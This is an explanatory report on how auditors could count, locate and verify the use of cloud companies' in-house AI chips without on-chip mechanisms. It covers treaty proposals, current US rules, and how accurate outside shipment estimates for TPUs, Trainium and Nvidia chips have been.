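# Auditing the AI chips that cloud companies build for themselves, without on-chip mechanisms

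## What would an audit of in-house AI chips have to show?

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the matrix arithmetic behind neural networks. Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators and sells them to other companies. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, buy many of Nvidia's chips but also design their own. Google has the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. Each company runs most of its in-house accelerators in its own data centers, to train AI models or for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

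Any rule that limits, licenses or registers AI computing power needs someone to check what companies report. The chips can report on themselves, or an independent auditor can work from factory and purchase records, electricity measurements, satellite images and site visits. In-house AI chips are hard to audit this second way because the company that fills in the report also designed the chip, ordered it, installed it and decides what runs on it.

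### The four programmes

Google has the largest in-house chip programme. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's main design partner, Broadcom, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Josh You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100.

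Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, forecasts about 4 million TPUs for 2026 and 7 million for 2028. An analyst note from the firm Fubon predicts that Google will deploy 12 to 15 million of its ninth-generation chips by 2028, though TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) listed this as a rumour.

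Amazon told investors in February 2026 that more than 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI uses that number as its best estimate for the end of 2025. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an investor call in October 2026 that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is more than two million a year, but the figure is for AI accelerators in general, and Amazon installs Nvidia's as well as its own. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) that Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027.

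Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips. Microsoft runs its Maia 200 in the United States, Europe and Australia. It intends to make Maia the main hardware for AI across its products from 2027, with enough chips to draw several gigawatts, according to The Straits Times's *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026) cites a report of talks over manufacturing capacity for more than 300,000 of the next Maia chips in 2027. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and plans a new generation roughly every six months.

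### From design to data hall

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, shows how such a chip is made. Google's engineers set the architecture. Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the manufacturing order with TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the processor dies on silicon wafers. Memory makers supply the 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in each Ironwood, in stacks that sit right beside the processor. Advanced packaging then joins two processor dies and the memory into one finished accelerator. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.

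After packaging, the chip needs a circuit board, power hardware and testing to become a working module. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood module costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce and that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for it. An assembler mounts the modules in servers and racks. The racks go to a data hall, where Google can link up to 9,216 Ironwoods into a single system that it calls a superpod.

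The other companies follow the same route with different partners. Amazon's design house, Annapurna Labs, does much of the design work on Trainium, with help from the firms Marvell and Alchip. Marvell has also worked on Maia, and Broadcom supplies MTIA. TSMC makes the chips for all four programmes. Wiwynn builds and integrates servers and racks for Amazon at a plant in Socorro, Texas, which Amazon (2026) announced it would help expand.

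This concentration helps an auditor because a few companies' records cover most of the production, though no single partner's records cover all of it. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is Google's partner on one of the two eighth-generation TPUs, so a count based only on Broadcom's invoices would miss those chips. TechSpot also cites reports that Intel has won orders for millions of TPUs after Google tested Intel's packaging.

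A shipped chip also may not be installed yet, because delivered hardware can take weeks or months to get running. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that he often wondered whether customers would deploy the chips on time (Millward, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, 2026). On any given day, many accelerators will be in crates, at an assembler's plant or in racks without power.

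### What goes missing when nobody resells the chip

When Nvidia sells an accelerator to a cloud company, Nvidia records revenue and the buyer records a cost. Their interests conflict, and neither can easily change the figure without the other noticing. Nvidia also knows who the customer is and usually where the chips went.

Sales records for an in-house accelerator end when the chip reaches the hyperscaler. Google pays Broadcom, and Broadcom pays TSMC and its other suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore uses the amount Google pays Broadcom as the price of a TPU. After that, there is no customer and no resale invoice. If the company moves 5,000 chips from Iowa to Finland, it records the transfer in its own inventory system, and a carrier and a customs office may also have records. The lack of a resale makes the chips only somewhat harder to count, but it makes it much harder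 to establish where they are and what they do, because the operator keeps nearly all of the relevant records.

In-house chips often have no export licence either. A licence application for a merchant chip lists the buyer, quantity and destination, which helps an auditor. Export rules also cover transfers within a company, but hyperscalers have put most of their own chips at home or in friendly countries, where American rules have mostly not required a licence.

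The share of these chips that is never sold is also shrinking. Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, though it still uses most of them itself or rents them out through its cloud, as Ghoshal reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Broadcom now delivers Ironwood TPUs in high volume to the AI company Anthropic as well as to Google, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026) reports that Anthropic has taken out $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, and that the cloud company Oracle will rent out TPUs from 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's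 *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium outside its own cloud in 2027, as Xie, Ahmad and Chu describe in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (2026).

These deals produce an outside invoice again, but they also divide responsibility for the chip. Google has used a data center startup, Fluidstack, to help deliver TPUs to Anthropic, according to The Information. One company may own a chip that sits in a second company's building and runs a third company's models. Epoch AI assigns rented computing power to the cloud company, not to the AI lab that uses it. An audit needs a similar rule, or some chips will appear on two companies' lists and others on none.

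### Three claims and two tests

In a report to an auditor, a hyperscaler would make three separate claims: how many accelerators it has, where they are, and what it uses them for. An auditor could have evidence for one claim and none for the others. For example, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each large company owns, but that work doesn't cover which countries the chips are in. Epoch AI divides their use into renting to cloud customers, work in the company's own AI labs, and AI features in its products, but calls the relative ranking of these categories "quite unclear to us".

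Even the number of chips needs careful definition. Nvidia's chief executive once gave a figure of six million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two dies in each package separately, and there were only three million packages. Ironwood also has two processor dies, and Google's ninth generation will have four, so a count could be misread by a factor of two or four unless the rule specifies the finished package as its unit. The rule also has to specify a date and the stage at which a chip counts, since a word like Amazon's "landed" could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were in operation.

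Each claim can be wrong in two ways, because the company's list may include items that don't exist or leave out items that do. Financial auditors have long checked for these errors separately, using an existence test for the first and a completeness test for the second.

| Claim | Existence test | Completeness test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Every chip on the list is real | The company has no chips that are not on the list |
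| Location | Each chip is at the site the list gives | Declared sites hold no extra chips, and no other site holds any |
| Use | The reported work really ran on these chips | The chips did no other work |

Suppose that a company lists 10,000 accelerators at two data centers. The auditor draws 300 entries at random and finds all 300 chips in the racks. If 1% of the entries were fictitious, the chance of finding every chip in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the list is almost entirely genuine. But the company also has 2,000 chips in a rented hall that it never mentioned. Even checking all 10,000 entries would not reveal them, because they are not on the list. The list therefore passes the existence test but fails the completeness test, since the company actually has 12,000 chips.

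To find the other 2,000 chips, the auditor has to start from a source other than the company's list. If the design partner's invoices show 12,000 deliveries, the auditor can check each delivery against the list and find the ones with no entry. A company under a cap has a motive to leave chips out and little motive to invent them, so completeness, though harder to test, matters more for most regulatory purposes.

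A complete production count would also help the auditor check where the chips are. If the auditor knows that suppliers delivered 12,000 chips, and finds 12,000 different chips at the declared data centers, none remain for a hidden one. This works only if the auditor can tell the chips apart, since otherwise the company could move the same racks between sites ahead of the visits. The count must also be very accurate, because a 1% error in a fleet of two million is 20,000 chips, more than two full Ironwood superpods.

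### Three kinds of operator

The amount of evidence an audit needs depends on what the auditor suspects. In the simplest case, the operator tries to report correctly but makes mistakes. Its staff may undercount by forgetting spares and chips under repair, or overcount by including a delivery that is still at the assembler. A supplier's records are unlikely to contain the same mistakes, so comparing the two companies' ordinary records should reveal most of them.

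An operator that shades its reports keeps accurate records but interprets the reporting rules in its own favor. It might count only chips that are switched on, or leave out chips it has leased to a customer, arguing that the customer should report them. Each choice may be defensible, but the errors all favor the operator. The main remedy is precise definitions, along with access to the underlying records. Such an operator doesn't forge records, because employees, suppliers and its financial auditors would all have to stay silent.

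The hardest case is an operator that conceals chips with a state's help. A government can order a domestic supplier to falsify its records, keep inspectors out of a building on security grounds, or withhold customs and grid data. The most useful records against such an operator are those held in another country. For example, the American government has no direct authority over TSMC's wafer and packaging records in Taiwan. That protection weakens as work moves to Intel or to assembly plants in Texas. Domestic regulators will mostly deal with mistakes and slightly misleading reports, while parties to a treaty have to consider that other parties may be hiding chips.

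### Where the chip ends

An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts the chip's identity, location or use. The best-known example is attestation, in which the chip issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, software or state. Other examples are a usage counter in the firmware and a lock that stops the chip from working without a valid licence. The operator of an in-house AI chip designs these features itself, so they are weaker evidence against the operator.

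Evidence is off-chip if collecting it doesn't rely on the chip to do anything. For example, an inspector can read a serial number printed on the package, check a tamper-evident seal on a rack, or read a facility meter, which measures a building's electricity supply from outside the chips and servers. The operator's purchase ledgers and job logs are also off-chip, but an auditor has to treat them as the operator's own claims. Some features allow both on-chip and off-chip checks. If a manufacturer prints a serial number on the package and also stores it in the silicon, reading the label is an off-chip check, but querying the chip for the number relies on an on-chip mechanism.

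## What do proposals and laws ask auditors to check?

No treaty on AI chips exists, but researchers have drafted several, which would require auditors to check far more than any current law does. Most start with hardware because an inspector can count chips, while anyone can copy data or code in secret.

### Inspections at data centers and chip factories

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways for countries to check whether another country is keeping an agreement. Five don't need that country's permission, including satellite images, customs data and reports from whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on features built into the chips that would report the chips' location or any forbidden use.

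In a data center, inspectors would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, add up the site's computing power and look for signs of tampering. In a chip factory, they would estimate output from the floor area and the number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, because both limit how many chips a plant can make.

The paper covers "AI-capable chips", so its methods apply to TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's products. Inspectors could check the number and location of chips without on-chip mechanisms. Checking how the chips are used is harder. Wasil and colleagues think that data center inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect an unauthorized training run, and they list doctored logs as one way to cheat. If the chips were designed in-house, the company under inspection would also have designed the logging.

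*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses on this harder problem. It concludes that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One of its schemes would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and create a separate data center, checked by all sides, to run computations on confidential data without revealing it.

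Harack and colleagues write about "AI-specialized computational hardware", which includes in-house accelerators. Their scheme needs on-chip mechanisms if the hardware it adds depends on the accelerator's firmware, but not if that hardware can observe the accelerator from outside. They also assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, auditors will have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

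### A register of chip clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training runs using more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². To enforce these limits, the coalition would bring the vast majority of AI chips into monitored sites.

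The draft's definition of AI chips explicitly includes TPUs. Its rules apply to any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so seven of Google's Ironwood TPUs, with 192 gigabytes each, would exceed the limit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them or if they work together on a task.

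Each country would have to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, how they connect to each other, and their serial numbers "where available". Countries would have to update it at least every 90 days. At the pace Amazon's chief executive described, one accelerator every 14 seconds, Amazon alone would install about 555,000 chips in 90 days.

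The coalition would therefore also track new chips, from the production of memory and processor dies through packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Any factory where the coalition couldn't do this would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex they haven't written.

Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments use sales records to find existing chips. In-house chips have no resale record, so the auditor would have to use the manufacturing partners' records instead.

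Other provisions would fill gaps in the records of in-house chips. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own borders, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until the coalition certified that they had been destroyed, so an operator couldn't explain a missing chip by claiming to have scrapped it.

Hyperscalers could generally keep ownership of their chips and leave them in place. Inspectors would have ongoing access and could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work. The draft allows on-chip mechanisms but doesn't depend on them, because Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years. If inspectors can't establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch the chips off. The draft could therefore work without attestation,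 but operators might have to leave expensive hardware idle.

The plan also needs Taiwan's cooperation because TSMC makes the chips for all four hyperscalers. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its place in a treaty led partly by China, but Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

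*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including these three. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include some tracking of production, but only three of the eight specify inspections of chip factories. Omitting these inspections is a weakness for in-house chips, because production is the main stage at which companies other than the operator handle them.

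### How a limit determines the acceptable error

Some proposals limit the total number of operations in a training run, and others limit how many operations per second a cluster can perform. Counting chips directly helps to enforce only the limit on speed, but a cluster's speed also limits how quickly it can reach a given total. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They chose 16 partly because the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could then train small models, but would need two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴.

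Koopmanschap and Barten also list the limits in two other proposals from 2025. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit those above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher, at 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so these limits correspond to between about 100 and 100,000 H100s.

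A lower limit requires a more accurate count from the auditor. If the auditor could miss more chips than the limit allows, the company could build a forbidden cluster entirely out of the missed chips. The largest acceptable error, as a share of the company's chips, is therefore the limit divided by the total number of chips. The table shows this share for a company with one million chips, each as powerful as an H100.

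| Limit | Approximate size in H100s | Largest acceptable error |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring required | 16 | 0.0016% |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence required | 100 | 0.01% |
| Aguirre, licence required | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibited | 10,000 | 1% |
| Aguirre, prohibited | 100,000 | 10% |

A 1% error in a count of a million chips is 10,000 chips. An error of this size hardly matters in statistics on industry growth. If the latest count of TPU shipments were off by 1%, the reported quarterly increase of 65% would change by less than two percentage points. But under a limit of 16 chips, the missing 10,000 could form 625 clusters that are each just small enough to escape monitoring. If the operator instead connected all 10,000, the chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours.

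This is the worst case. The 10,000 chips might be on repair benches or in delivery crates, where they would break no rule about clusters, but the auditor can't tell from the total alone.

An estimate of a company's total is very unlikely to be accurate to 0.0016%, so to enforce the lowest limits, an auditor would have to match individual chips by serial number. If the factory's list has a million numbers and inspectors find 999,990 of them, the auditor can ask the operator about each of the ten missing chips. The Scher draft would allow this only for chips whose serial numbers are available.

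The limits may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. A limit meant to prevent that capability would have to fall just as fast. An error that was barely acceptable at first would be nine times too large after two years, even if the company had bought no more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as limits fall, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of known chips does, because smaller sites are harder to find.

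### The law in December 2026

American law does not yet provide for an outside count of all of a hyperscaler's AI chips. The closest it came was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, along with its location and total computing power. That threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. The requirement applied regardless of who had designed the chips, but it relied on the companies' own reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

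A newer federal rule restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to import. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so such rentals were allowed. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know the data center will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

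The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The threshold applies to the combined computing power of data centers that operate as a single system. Because the controls define chips by performance, they also cover powerful in-house accelerators.

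To enforce the rule, the government has to know how much computing power each cloud company supplies to particular customers. That information is mostly in the company's contracts and billing records. The rule makes exporters, data centers and foundries investigate their customers and those customers' owners. Even if they do this perfectly, the government won't learn how many chips a cloud company has in total.

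The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports could help the government see where hyperscalers place chips abroad. But a hyperscaler that ships its own accelerators to its own data center may be the exporter, and would then be reporting on itself.

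State laws focus on the companies that develop AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. These duties depend on the models a company develops, so they don't produce a general inventory of the accelerators that cloud companies own or rent out.

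Members of Congress have also proposed three bills on advanced AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might be able to see records of a company's chips, but the power to evaluate models does not by itself allow them to inspect every data center.

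### Secrecy, security and cost

A complete register would show how much computing power each hyperscaler has, where it is expanding and how quickly it is adopting its newest chips. Companies have good reason to treat this information as a trade secret, since competitors would value it. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training run is under way, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. The Scher draft would let inspectors who check a training run view data only under supervision, and would bar them from taking data or storage devices away.

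These protections should work well for counting chips, because a list of serial numbers reveals little about a chip's design or the models running on it. They are less convincing for checking how chips are used, since inspectors may need to see the code and data. Harack and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and militaries to use AI for secret work, and designed their proposals to let inspectors check even this work without learning state secrets.

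Governments could also object that a register would help an enemy choose targets. The Scher draft strengthens this objection, because one of its reasons for concentrating chips in fewer places is to make them easier to disable if a country breaks the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centers are. If so, the register would reveal little about those sites, though it might reveal more about small ones. For sensitive sites, the draft would allow fewer visits by foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. An auditor without on-chip mechanisms would depend heavily there on cameras and on measurements of power and network traffic.

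Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. At the pace Amazon installs accelerators, each 14-day notice period would cover about 86,000 new ones, so inspectors would have to approve movements in large batches. Hyperscalers would have less trouble with the requirement to consolidate chips, since they already keep most of theirs in large data centers. For companies with small clusters, Scher and colleagues suggest moving the chips to a larger site and letting the owners use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

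They also note that the United States already stations inspectors in private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. Unlike a nuclear plant's reactors, though, the equipment in a growing data center may change every week as new racks arrive. Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility, warn that legal and commercial obstacles and disputes over sovereignty could stop enforcement before technical limits do.

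## How closely can outsiders count the chips from public data?

For a company with a million chips, even the loosest limit in the proposals above would require a count accurate to within 10%. Outside estimates from Epoch AI, which publishes its methods and corrections, were 15% too low for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and 79% too high for Amazon's Trainium2, two important chips whose makers have given a figure. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so nobody outside the company and its suppliers knows how far off the estimates are for the largest in-house programme.

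### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Broadcom sells TPUs to Google and reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from TPUs, then divides by an estimated price per chip.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips for its 2024 fiscal year, including networking chips, which pass data between accelerators. Broadcom's executives have told investors that custom accelerators bring in about 65 to 70% of the total, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the two main customers. Because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google's TPUs.

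Estimating the price takes more guesswork. Epoch AI first adds up what each TPU generation costs to make. It works out the cost of the processor dies from wafer prices, die sizes and the share of dies that work, and the cost of the memory from market prices. It estimates the packaging cost from TSMC's revenue and capacity, and adds an amount for the circuit board, power hardware, assembly and testing. To get the price, it divides the total cost by one minus Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the sale price left after production costs. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

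Epoch AI's best guess for the margin is around 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. Within that range, an Ironwood that costs $5,000 to make would sell for between $10,000 and about $14,300, and the same budget would buy 43% more chips at the lower price. Outside estimates of Ironwood's price vary even more. One semiconductor research firm put it at $8,000, The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

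Google also buys more than one TPU generation at a time, at very different prices. Epoch AI therefore has to estimate each generation's share of output in each quarter, using product announcements, industry reports and conversations with experts. It believes that TPU production tends to switch quickly from one generation to the next, while Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters.

Because most of these inputs are uncertain, the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90%. In January 2026, for example, it estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 301,000 chips of the v5e generation in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 184,000 to 443,000. The simulation covers only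 the uncertainty that the researchers put into it, so if their input ranges are too narrow, the resulting range will be too narrow as well.

Broadcom's AI chip revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI had to use rougher methods to estimate how much of it came from Google. It assumed that TPU spending grew in line with Google's total capital spending, which gave $12 billion to $13 billion. It also assumed that Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue, which gave $12 billion. It compared both results with analysts' estimates of $11 billion to $13 billion.

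### How much the mix of chips matters

The 2024 figures show how much the count depends on the production mix. The table uses Epoch AI's median prices and assumes that Google spent $7.25 billion on TPUs, the middle of the range, all on a single generation. This is only an illustration, because Google actually bought all three generations.

| If every chip were a | Price | Number of chips | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
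|---|---|---|---|
| v5e, a small chip for inference | $2,700 | 2.7 million | 0.53 million |
| v5p, a larger chip for training | $6,000 | 1.2 million | 0.56 million |
| v6e, the successor to the v5e | $4,100 | 1.8 million | 1.64 million |

The same money buys more than twice as many v5e chips as v5p chips, but almost the same computing power either way. Spending it on the v6e instead would triple the computing power. An auditor counting chips therefore has to know how Google divided its orders between the v5e and v5p, while one estimating computing power mainly needs to know how early the v6e arrived.

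Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for 2024 add up to about 2.19 million TPUs: 1.45 million v5e, 520,000 v5p and 210,000 v6e. The v6e made up a tenth of the chips but more than a quarter of the computing power.

These estimates include a revision from the same month, which shows how much the assumptions matter. Google and Broadcom had released no new count, but after feedback from experts, Epoch AI changed the production mix to make Google's switches between chip generations faster, and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. These changes raised the estimated total cost by less than 3%, the number of TPUs by about 5%, and their computing power by 36%.

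The 36% revision shows how much an informed outsider's estimate of Google's computing power can change without any new information from the company. It doesn't measure the error in the earlier estimate, because the new one could also be wrong.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Broadcom's published revenue helps to isolate the TPU, but no supplier's published revenue isolates Trainium. The outside firms that help Amazon design Trainium earn much less from it than Broadcom does from TPUs. The first estimate therefore started from buildings rather than supplier revenue.

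As part of Project Rainier, Amazon has built two very large data center campuses for the AI company Anthropic, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one near Canton, Mississippi. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that the two campuses held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They then had to decide what share of Amazon's total this was.

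They had some evidence that the campuses' share was large. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 had grown 150% in one quarter, just after the campuses started up. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and used far more of the chips than Amazon did itself. But SemiAnalysis also estimated that Anthropic already had about 15% of its Trainium capacity before the campuses opened, and Amazon had other uses for the chips. The estimate by You and colleagues put the share at about half, which gave a total of 2.5 million chips, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. Notes in the database described the team as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million.

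On February 5, 2026, Amazon disclosed a figure of more than 1.4 million chips. Epoch AI adopted that figure in March and cut its own estimate by 44%.

The total was too high because of two mistakes whose effects multiplied. First, the count at the campuses was probably too high, because it assumed that Amazon already had the million chips it planned to have running at New Carlisle by the end of 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 at that point and the Mississippi campus about 320,000, or roughly a million together. This difference accounts for a factor of 1.26. Second, the campuses' share of the total was set too low, at 52%. A million chips out of 1.4 million is about 74%, so using 52% inflated the total by a further factor of 1.42.

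The share is harder to fix. When Epoch AI reran the calculation with the lower campus figures and explicit ranges for each share, it still got 1.9 million, about a third too many, with a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Better satellite images would improve the count at the two campuses but would not show how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had put in its other data centers.

Morgan Stanley made a more accurate forecast in February 2025, when it used TSMC's allocations of packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. cited this work as giving a range of 1.1 million to 1.4 million, but thought that it "now looks like an underestimate". Epoch AI later called the forecast "quite consistent" with the total that Amazon disclosed, since Amazon had probably received about 300,000 of the chips in 2024.

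This is only one success, and it was partly luck. The forecast was almost a year old by the end of the period, and chips that TSMC packaged in December would not have reached Amazon by then. Epoch AI got the 300,000 for 2024 by taking a fifth of Amazon's own total, so that figure is not independent evidence. Still, the bank did not have to guess at a share, because it started from a supplier's capacity, which covers all the chips wherever Amazon installs them.

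The number of older chips is also uncertain. Estimates from SemiAnalysis imply that Amazon's suppliers made about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, while figures from the research firm Omdia imply about a million. Adding 1.4 million Trainium2 chips brings Amazon's total to either 1.6 million or 2.4 million. Epoch AI considers the difference unimportant for computing power because the older chips are only about 30% as powerful. But a difference of 800,000 chips would matter for a register meant to list every chip.

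### Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper

Nvidia's chip shipments should be the easiest to estimate. The company publishes its revenue from AI hardware each quarter, comments on how much came from each chip generation, and sells to many customers who talk to analysts about prices. It has also said that it shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding sales to China.

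Epoch AI's estimates for the same period were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Their total was only about 2% below Nvidia's because the two errors nearly cancelled out.

| Chip | Estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Trainium2, through the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

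The Hopper result makes the method look more accurate than it is. In January 2026, Epoch AI found an error in its code that had made Hopper prices too high. Correcting it pushed the count above Nvidia's figure, so the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly, and the total ended up almost where it had been. That was a reasonable use of new information, but the estimate now depends partly on Nvidia's figure, so comparing the two is not an independent test of the method.

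Epoch AI has not settled why it undercounted Blackwells. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but moving the revenue from the 300,000 extra Hoppers would add only about 200,000 of the 460,000 missing Blackwells. Overestimated prices could explain the rest. Epoch AI's figures imply an average of about $39,000 per Blackwell, and an average of $33,000 would have closed the whole gap. Epoch AI priced some cheaper versions of the chip as if they were the more expensive ones.

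The companies' figures also fell outside the stated ranges. Even if Blackwell shipments had reached the top of Epoch AI's 90% range in every quarter, the total would have been about 2.97 million, slightly below Nvidia's figure. Amazon's figure for Trainium2 was far outside the original range of 2 million to 3 million. Two misses are too few to measure how often such ranges fail, but an auditor should treat the ranges as narrower than the real uncertainty. Epoch AI says most of its ranges extend from the median by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which is already a difference of hundreds of thousands of chips.

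### Landed, delivered and operational

Some of the disagreement between counts comes from when companies count a chip, rather than from error. A company can count it when the foundry and its partners finish it, when a supplier delivers it, or when the operator starts running work on it.

Epoch AI tries to count chips that suppliers have delivered ready to install. Its TPU estimates come from Broadcom's revenue, so they include chips that Google has not yet switched on. Its campus figures for Trainium2 come from data centers that are already running, so they leave out chips in storage. Comparing the two would make Google's fleet look larger and Amazon's smaller than they are.

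Amazon's statement that 1.4 million chips had "landed" could refer to either stage. Epoch AI thinks it suggests operational chips, because Amazon also described them as fully subscribed, meaning that customers were using or had reserved all of them. In that case, Amazon would have had more chips on hand than it reported. But the figure seems to be for February 5, five weeks after the end of the year, so the total on December 31 would have been lower. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its year-end estimate and suggests an error of perhaps 10% for these questions of wording and timing. That is 140,000 chips, or about 94,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly the size of the largest cluster that Aguirre's proposal would allow.

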